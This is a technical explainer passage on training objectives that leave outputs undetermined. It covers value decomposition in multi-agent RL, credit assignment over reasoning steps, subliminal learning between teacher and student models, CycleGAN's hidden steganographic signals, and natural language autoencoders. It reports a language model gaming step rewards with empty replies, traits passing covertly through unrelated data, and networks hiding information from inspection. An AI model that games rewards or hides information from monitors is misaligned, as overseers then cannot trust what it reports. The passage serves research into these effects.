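Preference data determine only the differences between scores, but in other tasks the data determine only a total, and the user needs its parts. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, for example, several agents act at once and receive a single reward for the whole team. Each agent has to choose its own action, often without seeing what the others see.

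Value decomposition gives each agent i a utility Qᵢ(aᵢ), a score for each of its possible actions. Training combines the utilities into a value for the team, and the loss compares only this team value with its target. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, simply add the utilities:

Q_team(a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(a₁) + … + Qₙ(aₙ).

After training, each agent takes the action that maximises its own utility. The fitted team value is the sum of these utilities, so the separate choices also maximise it. This method is called VDN, and its loss does not require any utility to predict the reward that an individual agent earned. In tasks with several steps, the training target includes an estimate of later rewards, but in the examples below it is just the reward.

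In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe QMIX, which replaces the sum with a small mixing network whose weights cannot be negative. The team value never falls when one utility rises, so agents can still choose their actions separately. QMIX leaves the utilities freer than a sum does, because halving Q₁ and doubling its weight in the mixing network leaves the team value unchanged. In *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) accordingly treat a utility as an ordering of actions, not a prediction of performance.

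### When the data contain every combination

Suppose the data contain every combination of the agents' actions, and two sets of utilities, Q and Q′, each add up to exactly the observed reward in every case. Let Dᵢ = Q′ᵢ − Qᵢ.

1. Both sets give the same total for every combination, so D₁(a₁) + … + Dₙ(aₙ) = 0 for all of them.
2. Take two combinations that differ only in agent 1's action, which is a in one and b in the other. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves D₁(a) = D₁(b).
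3. D₁ is therefore a constant, and the same argument applies to every other agent. By step 1, the constants sum to zero.

A constant added to all of an agent's utilities doesn't change which action is best, so every exact fit leads to the same choices.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for rewards that no sum can fit exactly, in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. They assume the agents chose their actions independently and every combination of actions has a positive probability. The least-squares fit is then unique up to constants that sum to zero, and each agent ranks its actions by the average reward that followed them.

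This ranking can be wrong. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses a repair game with two redundant components that shows the limits of VDN and QMIX. Suppose one working component is enough, and the rewards are as follows.

| | Agent 2 repairs | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 repairs | 2 | 4 |
| Agent 1 waits | 3 | 0 |

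If all four combinations are equally common, repairing has a higher average reward than waiting for agent 1 (3 against 1.5) and for agent 2 (2.5 against 2), so both agents repair and earn 2 instead of 4. More data would not help, because the error comes from the additive form. QMIX cannot fit this table either, because a repair by agent 2 raises the reward when agent 1 waits and lowers it when agent 1 repairs.

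### Two agents that always act alike

Missing combinations cause a different problem, even when the reward is a sum. Suppose two agents can each choose A or B, and the data include only cases where both make the same choice. The reward is 1 when both choose A and 0 when both choose B. The table lists three sets of utilities, each written as (utility of A, utility of B).

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Value of A, A | Value of B, B | Value of A, B | Agent 2 chooses |
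|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, 0) | (½, 0) | 1 | 0 | ½ | A |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Either |
| (3, 0) | (−2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 3 | B |

All three fits have zero loss. The data require only that the two agents' preferences for A over B add up to 1, so agent 2's preference can be any number. In the last row, agent 2 chooses B because the fit gives the unseen combination A, B a value of 3, higher than any reward in the data. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Coupled Value Factorization* (2023) warns of such overestimates outside the data.

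The starting point and the step sizes determine which solution gradient descent reaches, as with the three outputs that must sum to 6. If it adjusts the utilities directly, starting from zero with equal step sizes, both agents reach (½, 0). If it starts from zero but agent 1's step size is nine times agent 2's, agent 1 reaches (0.9, 0) and agent 2 reaches (0.1, 0). If the agents start at (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0), equal step sizes lead to the last row of the table.

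One more observation would remove the ambiguity. If the combination A, B earns a reward of r, agent 2's preference for A must be 1 − r. In general, n agents with m actions each have mⁿ combinations, but determining an additive reward takes only 1 + n(m − 1) of them. One combination and all those that differ from it in a single agent's action are enough. For five agents with ten actions each, that is 46 combinations out of 100,000.

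*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a related result for games learned from comparisons. Data that cover only the desired joint behaviour are not enough to learn it, but data that also cover each agent deviating alone are enough to find a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. Recorded data may lack these deviations. *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (2026) points out that combinations of actions can be missing even when each agent's own actions are well represented. In the example, both agents try both actions.

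### Lazy agents

With the utilities (1, 0) and (0, 0), agent 2 has no reason to prefer either action. This resembles the "lazy agent" problem that Sunehag and colleagues describe in systems where one learner controls the whole team. One agent learns a useful policy, and the other learns to do little because its exploration would disrupt the first and lower the team's reward. VDN was partly a remedy for this, but they also saw a lazy agent with VDN in a game of fetching objects, when the agents did not share weights. In another run, the learned utilities divided the team's value sensibly.

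An arbitrary split may thus produce a lazy agent, but discouraged exploration can also produce one, even where the data fix the utilities. Laziness also occurs when no utilities are summed. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studies ReMA, a system in which one language model plans and another carries out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning model often produced blank steps, which led to wrong answers. Its measured influence on later steps was much smaller than the planner's. Before training, this imbalance was absent or weaker.

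### What a richer mixing function changes

The word "incomplete" in Baisero and colleagues' title refers to the team values that VDN and QMIX cannot represent, not to missing data. Their method, QFIX, computes

Q_team(a) = w(a)·(u₁ + … + uₙ) + b,

where uᵢ is agent i's utility for its action minus its highest utility, so it is never positive. The positive weight w depends on all the actions together. The best combination is always the one where every uᵢ is zero, but the values of the others can be anything below b.

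QFIX can therefore fit the repair game exactly. One solution has b = 4 and u = −1 when agent 1 waits or agent 2 repairs. Its weights are 2 when both agents repair, ½ when only agent 2 repairs, and 4 when both wait. These values reproduce the table, and each agent's best action is now the right one.

Baisero and colleagues added this correction to two existing methods, VDN and QMIX. In nine StarCraft II battle scenarios, with five runs each, it raised both to about the level of QPLEX, an earlier and more complicated method that can represent the same range of team values. Averaged over the scenarios, the corrected methods did slightly better than QPLEX and trained more stably. For the smallest battles with one of the game's races, the corrected VDN used a mixing model with 20,000 weights, compared with 135,000 for QPLEX. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents, the corrected QMIX did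 best on the three harder layouts.

The correction does not supply missing combinations. In the example of agents that act alike, QFIX can make agent 2 prefer B and still fit both rewards, with b = 3 and weights of 2 and 3. A less restrictive form for the team value can still help with recorded data. Wang and colleagues trained several methods on the same fixed datasets for nine StarCraft II maps. VDN did poorly, while QPLEX and another method with a less restrictive form did best.

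### One reward for many steps

A total reward can also cover the steps taken by a single agent. A language model that solves a mathematics problem may receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and nothing for the steps before it. If a three-step solution earns 1, the step rewards (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (5, −5, 1) all add up to the right total. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agents in one software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Common training methods give every token the same credit.

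In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) infer step rewards by using least squares to fit a reward for each state and action, so that the sum over each recorded trajectory matches its total. Although errors in different steps can cancel, they prove that the fitted rewards give a good estimate of a new policy's total reward, given enough data covering the states and actions the policy visits. The data do not have to cover its whole trajectories. For example, a task with 20 steps, one state per step and two actions has 40 state-action pairs but over a million trajectories.

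The argument is similar to the proof for teams. When many trajectories pass through the same state, the data combine different beginnings with different endings. The errors can cancel in every combination only if all beginnings have the same error and all endings have the opposite error, and then they also cancel in combinations missing from the data.

This benefit largely disappears for language models that choose one token at a time. As Jia and colleagues note, the state then contains the whole text so far, so covering states and actions amounts to covering whole trajectories. Two different beginnings never lead to the same state, so trajectories that begin differently can be linked only through the network's generalisation between similar texts.

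If some of the state is hidden, even the sign of a step's credit can be undetermined. In an example from Zhang, a hidden coin toss decides whether an agent takes action 1 or action 0, the visible text is always the same, and the reward is always 1. The same records fit two cases. In the first, action 1 would have worked every time, but action 0 would have failed whenever the agent took action 1, so action 1 is better by ½ on average. In the second, the actions are swapped, and action 1 is worse by ½. An experimenter can tell the cases apart by restoring the state from before the action and trying the alternative.

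### What makes one split better than another

Some changes to the split don't affect which action is best. Potential-based shaping, which *TRACE* (2026) lists among the older ways to give earlier feedback, adds φ(next state) − φ(current state) to each step's reward, for some function φ. The intermediate terms cancel along a trajectory. If φ is zero at the end, the total reward from any state onwards changes by −φ(current state), whatever the agent does next, so the best action stays the same. A good choice of φ can still speed up learning by giving the agent feedback at the step where it made a mistake instead of at the end.

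Other choices of step reward change the best policy. Let V be the average final reward when a fixed policy continues from a state, and Q the average after it takes a particular action there. The action's advantage is Q − V. Suppose an agent first goes left or right. If it goes left, it then chooses between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0. If it goes right, it always earns 0.8. The fixed policy chooses at random.

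| Path | Final reward | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the good action | 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Left, then the bad action | 0 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −0.15 − 0.5 = −0.65 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q goes right and misses the best reward. The advantages along any path add up to its final reward minus 0.65, the average reward at the start, so they rank the paths in the same order as the final rewards do. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy is a valid step reward in this sense, whereas Q can fail. Estimating advantages usually requires new data, such as repeated continuations from the middle of a solution.

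*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra continuations by training a second model with the DPO objective on pairs of better and worse trajectories. The reward at each step is this model's log-probability ratio. The loss depends only on sums of these ratios over whole trajectories. As in ordinary DPO, a sample of pairs leaves many of the ratios undetermined.

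Adding the step rewards to an outcome-only method raised success from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 86.3% to 91.7% on a visual puzzle. Training still used the outcome as well, which limits the harm from a poor split of the reward. A rival method with token-level rewards reached 81.5% on WebShop. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) gives one reason to prefer rewarding whole steps. The credit for each token depends on how the text is divided into tokens, but the total for a step depends only on the states before and after it.

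Outside knowledge can also help divide the total reward among steps. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose decision model to estimate the probability that each step made progress, without training it on step labels. The split then depends on that model's estimates as well as on the outcomes.

### Thinking without solving

Step rewards that do not have to match a total can also fail by teaching a model to produce thinking steps without solving the problem. This happened when Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained language models with step scores from a model trained on human labels of individual steps. The usual method credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards. In one training example, this made three high-scoring thinking steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps after them less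 likely.

Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, below the 39.5% the model scored before this training. Adding rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. Forcing the scores to add up to the final reward would have given a response with no answer a total of zero, but only if the data used to fit the scores included such responses.

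Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that the worst step determines the value of a response and further thinking steps cannot raise it. Accuracy reached 49.3% with step scores alone and 53.3% when final-answer rewards were added for a tenth of the problems. With step scores alone, the model still began to exploit them around training step 270, giving empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you."

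## Extra outputs that no loss touches

Some networks have outputs that no training loss includes. In the toy network with three weights, such an output rose from 1 to 1.41 because it shared a weight with an output that had a target. In larger networks, these extra outputs can carry so much information from the shared layers that a second network learns a task by copying those outputs.

Cloud and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2025, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, with a network that has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten outputs are logits for the ten digits, and the other three have no meaning.

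1. A teacher network starts from random weights and learns to classify 50,000 digits. Its loss is the cross-entropy of the ten class logits, so the three extra outputs receive no training signal.
2. A student starts from the same random weights as the teacher. It sees 60,000 images of random noise, and its loss compares only its extra outputs with the teacher's.
3. The researchers test the student's class logits on real digits.

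The student is trained without digit images, labels or the teacher's class logits. Across 100 runs, it still classified an average of 55.3% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

### Which parts have to match

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions in a smaller network, with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 extra outputs. Their teacher reached 96.4% accuracy. In the table, a head is the set of weights that turns the last hidden layer into one group of outputs.

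| Condition | Student's accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same initialisation as the teacher | 75.16% |
| No training | 8.37% |
| Different initialisation | 9.52% |
| Same initialisation, shared layers frozen | 8.37% |
| Same initialisation, both heads frozen | 73.11% |

With the shared layers frozen, the student is exactly as accurate as an untrained one, because only the weights of the extra head can change and the class logits do not depend on them. The class head receives no gradient in any condition, so the successful students classify digits by applying their initial random class head to a hidden layer that training has changed. Li and colleagues give no spread for these numbers, so the gap between 75% and 73% may be due to chance.

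The student with a different initialisation had both a different hidden layer and different heads, so its failure does not show which difference matters. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found on MNIST that transfer depends on compatible output heads and does not require a closely matched initialisation. For example, suppose teacher and student have the same two heads, and the extra head has as many independent outputs as the last hidden layer has units. If the student matches the teacher's extra outputs on an image, it must also match the teacher's last hidden vector, so its class head produces the teacher's logits however its earlier layers were initialised. With fewer extra outputs, matching them fixes only part of the hidden vector, and the rest depends on the initialisation.

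### One step of transfer

Li and colleagues explain the transfer by following one training step in each network. Let θ be the weights of the shared layers, which start at the same values in teacher and student. Let J_z be the matrix of derivatives of the class logits on a digit x with respect to θ, with one row per logit, and let J_h be the corresponding matrix for the extra outputs on a noise image u.

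1. The teacher takes a gradient step on x. As before, the derivative of its loss with respect to the logits is p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the labels. With step size η_T, the shared weights move by Δ_T = η_T J_zᵀ(y − p).
2. This changes the teacher's extra outputs on u by approximately J_hΔ_T, although no loss scores them.
3. The student still has the original weights, so its extra outputs on u differ from the teacher's by this change. A gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student's shared weights by Δ_S = η_S J_hᵀJ_hΔ_T.
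4. The student's class logits on x then change by approximately J_zΔ_S = η_Sη_T J_zJ_hᵀJ_hJ_zᵀ(y − p).

With M = J_zJ_hᵀ, the last expression becomes η_Sη_T MMᵀ(y − p). For any vector v,

vᵀMMᵀv = ‖Mᵀv‖²,

which is never negative. Taking v = y − p shows that the student's logits cannot move against the direction that lowers the loss on x. The student never sees the label, but the label determined the teacher's step, and the student copies a trace of that step.

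Suppose there are two classes, two shared weights and one extra output. Each class logit equals one of the weights, and the derivatives of the extra output with respect to the weights are (2, 1). Then M is the column (2, 1). If the first class is correct and both probabilities are ½, then y − p = (½, −½) and MMᵀ(y − p) = (1, ½). Both logits rise, but the correct one rises more. If the derivatives were (1, 1) instead, the result would be (0, 0). The teacher's step would raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount, leaving the extra output unchanged. The student would then have nothing to copy and would not improve, which is why the guarantee is only that its step does no harm.

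It also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. If their weights differ, the student's derivatives give a matrix M_S and the teacher's give M_T, and the product M_SM_Tᵀ can move the student toward or away from the correct class. With M_S = (2, 1) and M_T = (1, 2), the logits in the example change by (−1, −½), so the correct class's logit falls by more than the other's.

If the teacher's step uses many digits at once, then to first order the student's step cannot raise the average loss over those digits, though it can still raise the loss on a single digit.

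### How many extra outputs, and which images

The rank of MMᵀ is at most the number of extra outputs. In the example, a single extra output can move the class logits only along (2, 1). If we add a second extra output with derivatives (0, 1), the logits move by (1, 0) instead of (1, ½), so the gap between the classes grows by 1 instead of ½.

Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply as they increased the number of extra outputs from one to ten, levelling off somewhere between five and ten and reaching about 83% at best. In *zroe1's shortform*, a forum user describes a related measurement on an MNIST classifier. The number of directions in which the student's last hidden layer clearly differed from an untrained one roughly equalled the number of extra outputs.

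The limit applies to each noise image separately. Different images activate different hidden units and so give different matrices, whose sum can have more independent directions than any one of them. Kitkana and Arora's student networks had only three extra outputs, and the loss compared these after a softmax. Adding the same number to all three outputs doesn't change the softmax, so each noise image provided only two independent numbers.

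The kind of image also matters. Uniform and Gaussian noise worked best in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Real digits transferred less, and digits with shuffled pixels or a single constant image did worse still or failed. Li and colleagues suggest that noise reaches all directions in the shared layers, while structured images reach only some. Overlap with the test images cannot explain the result, because in a network with one hidden layer, M grows with the inner product of the two images, and two digits usually have a larger inner product than a digit and a noise image. The advantage of noise more likely comes from how evenly a large set of noise images covers the possible inputs.

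### Many steps

The guarantee does not cover the thousands of steps a real teacher takes. Suppose two shared weights are still at distances a = 1 and b = 2 from the teacher's final values, and the classification loss is ½a² + ½b² − 0.9ab, which is lowest when both distances are zero. The loss starts at 0.7. If the extra output depends only on the first weight, a student that copies it perfectly brings a to 0 and leaves b at 2. Its classification loss rises to 2, even though it has moved closer to the teacher.

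Li and colleagues split the student's change on a digit into three parts. The first comes from the teacher's steps on that same digit and keeps the form MMᵀ. The second arises because the derivatives drift as the weights move, and the third comes from the teacher's steps on all the other digits. They assume but do not prove that the second and third parts are noise that averages out over time.

Kitkana and Arora tested whether it holds by comparing the gradient of the loss on the extra outputs with the gradient of the classification loss on real digits at every step of the student's training. If their inner product is positive, a small gradient step that lowers the first loss also lowers the second. It was positive on 78% of steps. The average cosine between the gradients was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with as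 many dimensions as this network has weights, about 270,000, typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in absolute value. The alignment was weak but persistent, and it was strongest early in training, when the classification loss fell fastest.

To test whether the alignment causes the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed it by subtracting the copying gradient's component along the classification gradient whenever their inner product was positive. Accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, while the loss on the extra outputs followed almost the same curve as before. The two students therefore copied the extra outputs about equally well, but only one could read digits. However, the intervention removed the steps' helpful components and kept the harmful ones, so part of the fall may come from harm that the helpful components normally offset.

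Liminal training, a milder intervention, adds a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to their starting values early on and then fades to zero. It had suppressed this kind of transfer in small language models, but it had little effect in the digit experiment. It weakened the alignment during the first pass through the data, yet the students still reached 49.0%.

### A preference for cats

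In language models, the part left free is the same outputs on inputs outside the training data. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it to love a certain animal. They had the teacher continue sequences of random numbers, then trained a student on these sequences. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the prompt, and acquired the teacher's preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. The loss scores only the student's predictions within number sequences, not its answers about animals.

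Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, and 10,000 number sequences. They asked each model for its favourite animal 2,000 times.

| Model | Answers naming cats |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3.1% |
| Student of a teacher with no preference | 2.9% |
| Student of a teacher told to love cats | 91.1% |

The control student shows that training on numbers does not by itself create the preference. The input matters, as it does with digits. When the teacher answered medical questions instead of continuing numbers, with every mention of cats removed, the student's rate was 34.3%.

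In another experiment, students learned to match only some of the 3,584 coordinates of the teacher's final hidden state. Matching one coordinate gave a rate of about 6%, two to five gave 50% to 63%, and 500 gave about 88%. A few numbers per token are therefore enough if the student sees many tokens.

Transfer between different models is much weaker. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that learning the teacher's number predictions moves a student toward the teacher's preference only if the student's weights connect the numbers and the preference in the same way as the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured the difference in small models that vary in one respect at a time. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than every control student, and the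 median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and saw their original training data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared initialisation is not strictly necessary in language models, but most of the effect depends on what the two models share.

Simple statistics may be one way transfer happens between models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws with the same overall frequencies. Between copies of the same model, this kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

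### Learned skills and sampled tokens

A model can already express a preference for cats when prompted to. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a skill the student lacks can pass to it in the same way. They created a small random network that maps four integers to four others, and trained a language model, the teacher, on 50,000 examples of the network's behaviour. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions. The researchers removed all text with digits or words related to the task, and trained a student on the rest.

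The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model explains. The teacher reached 0.92. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest next tokens, filtered in the same way, reached 0.38. The best linear formula reached 0.27, so the student had learned some of the network's nonlinear behaviour. For two other random networks, the students reached only 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas.

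A student trained only on the tokens the teacher sampled reached 0.00. It learned to answer with four integers every time, which the original model did in 0.1% of cases, but it learned nothing measurable about the function.

Students learned other skills from sampled tokens alone. A student of a teacher trained to count letters improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy by learning from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Dubiński and colleagues also trained teachers to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students that learned from the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of questions with female names, and never for questions with male names or no names. A student that saw only sampled tokens reached 17.0% at its best and 8.5% at the end, after 4.5 million sequences, but the two rates are not strictly comparable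 because it had a different kind of teacher.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that transfer is less surprising when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities than when it trains only on samples. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain why the difference is so large. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a known vector to its activations, the numbers it computes internally, and measured how well the student recovered that vector. The student recovered it almost exactly from a few hundred examples with full probabilities, but was still well short of that after tens of thousands with sampled tokens.

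In their analysis, the first gradient points along FΔ rather than the trait vector Δ, where the matrix F describes how strongly each direction affects the predictions on the training text. The matrix J_hᵀJ_h has the same role in the digit experiment. Suppose F multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.01, and the trait is (1, 1). The gradient is then (1, 0.01). Repeated steps can still recover the trait, because the student keeps moving in the weak direction after the strong one has converged. In effect, training divides the weak component of the gradient by 0.01. If sampling adds an error of 0.02 to that component, the error becomes 2, which is larger than the trait itself. A skill that depends on many weak directions would suffer most, which might be why the random network's function did not survive sampling.

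### One direction, or an artefact of low-rank training

Two papers from June 2026 explain subliminal learning differently. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that a single direction carries most of the effect. They averaged the difference that the system prompt makes to the teacher's activations and obtained a steering vector, which shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They then intervened at both ends of the process:

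- A teacher without the prompt but with the vector added still passed on the preference. A teacher with the prompt but without its component along the vector passed on almost nothing.
- Training shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Adding this shift to the original model produced the preference, and undoing it in the student removed more than half of the preference.

The account also predicts which preferences transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that steering could induce in the original model were mostly the same ones that students acquired. Even random vectors passed from teacher to student, but they produced no visible trait. Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains everything.

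Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to the training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a product BA to each weight matrix. The rank r, the number of columns of B, limits how many independent directions the change can have. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at low and high ranks and strongest in between, peaking at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights directly (full fine-tuning).

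The effect was also sensitive to the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with none, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt recovered most of the effect.

The two accounts overlap. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, and Nief and colleagues found that the strongest single direction of a low-rank adapter accounted for most of the effect. But the accounts predict different results. If the effect is an artefact of LoRA, it should not occur without LoRA, however much data the student is trained on, but if it is a single steering vector, one vector should reproduce whatever the student has learned.

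Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about LoRA in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, which was much too low for the lowest ones. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank, transfer no longer peaked at middle ranks but fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, but repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times did not have the same effect.

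"Best" here means the rate with the most transfer. When Feng and colleagues instead chose the rate that gave the best predictions of new number sequences, transfer still fell with rank for cats and dolphins, but for owls and dogs it was low at every rank. Other results also count against the artefact account. Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in a small model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), all 12 students still gave the teacher's trait a higher probability at rank 256, and the average gain was almost the same as at rank 8.

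Dubiński and colleagues tested the other prediction by optimising a steering vector directly on each skill. For the random network, the vector did as well as the student on integers like those in the teacher's training, with an R² of 0.39 against 0.38. When they added ½ to every input, the vector's R² fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. In letter counting, the vector reached 48.8% against 59.8% for the best student. The highest count in the training data was ten. The vector never gave a correct count above that, while the best student did in 11.1% of cases. A single vector is therefore not enough for these skills. But the vector acted at only one layer and one token, so a richer form of steering might still be enough, and the result does not contradict the account of simple preferences.

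A more direct test of both accounts would be to undo the shift along the steering vector in a student that acquired its preference through full fine-tuning. If the preference disappeared, a single direction would be responsible even without LoRA. Feng and colleagues ran a similar test on the weights of a fully fine-tuned student that named owls in 86% of answers. When they kept only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, the rate fell to 2%. It rose to 52% when they enlarged that direction to the size of the whole change, and to 86% with the eight strongest directions. The preference was present in a few directions, though the whole change was spread over about 2,000.

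Feng and colleagues suggest that many different changes to a student fit the same number sequences. Some make the student memorise individual sequences, while a simpler one makes it imitate the teacher's preference. A low adapter rank or a penalty on the weights favours the simpler change, and so does more data, because every new sequence makes memorising harder. They repeated the experiment with French answers and female names. Students with adapters of rank 3 to 8 acquired the behaviour most strongly. Fully fine-tuned students did not acquire it at any learning rate, although they matched the teacher's predictions on the number sequences equally well.

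## Text and images trained only to be decoded back

A loss can also score an output only by what a second network recovers from it. In CycleGAN, an image-translation method from 2017, one network turns aerial photographs into street maps and another turns maps back into photographs. Two other networks penalise maps and photographs that look unrealistic. A cycle-consistency loss compares each photograph with the version rebuilt from its map, and each map with the version rebuilt from its photograph.

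Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. The rebuilt photographs contained details missing from the maps. For example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the rebuilt photograph, although the map showed only plain grey there. When the researchers increased the contrast of the maps, a faint, fine-grained pattern appeared even in regions that had looked empty.

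Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, so most of the information was in the fine pattern rather than in the visible map.

Photographs with different roof colours and trees can correspond to the same map. Without a hidden signal, the second network would have to guess these details, and the cycle-consistency loss penalises wrong guesses. The first network can avoid that penalty by hiding the details in the map, in a signal too faint to make the map look unrealistic. Both networks adapted to this solution, and as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make the second network produce a chosen photograph.

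### Any shared code will do

In general, an encoder E turns an input x into a message E(x), a decoder D tries to recover x from the message, and the loss is ‖x − D(E(x))‖². Let σ be any reversible relabelling of the messages. If the encoder applies σ to its messages and the decoder first undoes it, the result is

D(σ⁻¹(σ(E(x)))) = D(E(x)),

so the loss is the same. With ten possible messages there are already 3,628,800 relabellings. Suppose an encoder writes "dog" for pictures of dogs and "cake" for pictures of cakes. If it swaps the two words and the decoder adapts, every message is false but the loss is unchanged.

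An extra loss on the message can exclude some codes. CycleGAN's penalty on unrealistic maps excludes maps obviously covered in dots, but not maps with a faint pattern. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves the relabelling result for systems whose messages are English text. So even a perfect reconstruction score does not guarantee that the messages are true when taken at face value.

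### How natural language autoencoders work

A language model's activations are lists of thousands of numbers that people cannot read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a method for translating them into English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study, called the target model.

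- The **activation verbaliser** receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of a few short passages.
- The **activation reconstructor** consists of the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description and computes an estimate of the activation.

If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the estimate, the loss is the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖². Researchers usually report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the loss divided by the variance, the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If the variance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The FVE is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean.

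Training has two stages. In the first, the supervised warm start, Claude reads passages of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. The FVE after this stage is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

In the second stage, the two parts train together on the reconstruction loss. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser affects the loss only through the words it samples, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. A KL penalty discourages it from writing very differently from how it did after the warm start. The FVE eventually reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

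Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. The descriptions are readable English because of the initialisation and the KL penalty.

A verbaliser could also score well by copying the original text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copying in their descriptions, but it did not dominate. Their verbaliser could not copy a whole text because the texts were longer than the maximum description length.

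### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

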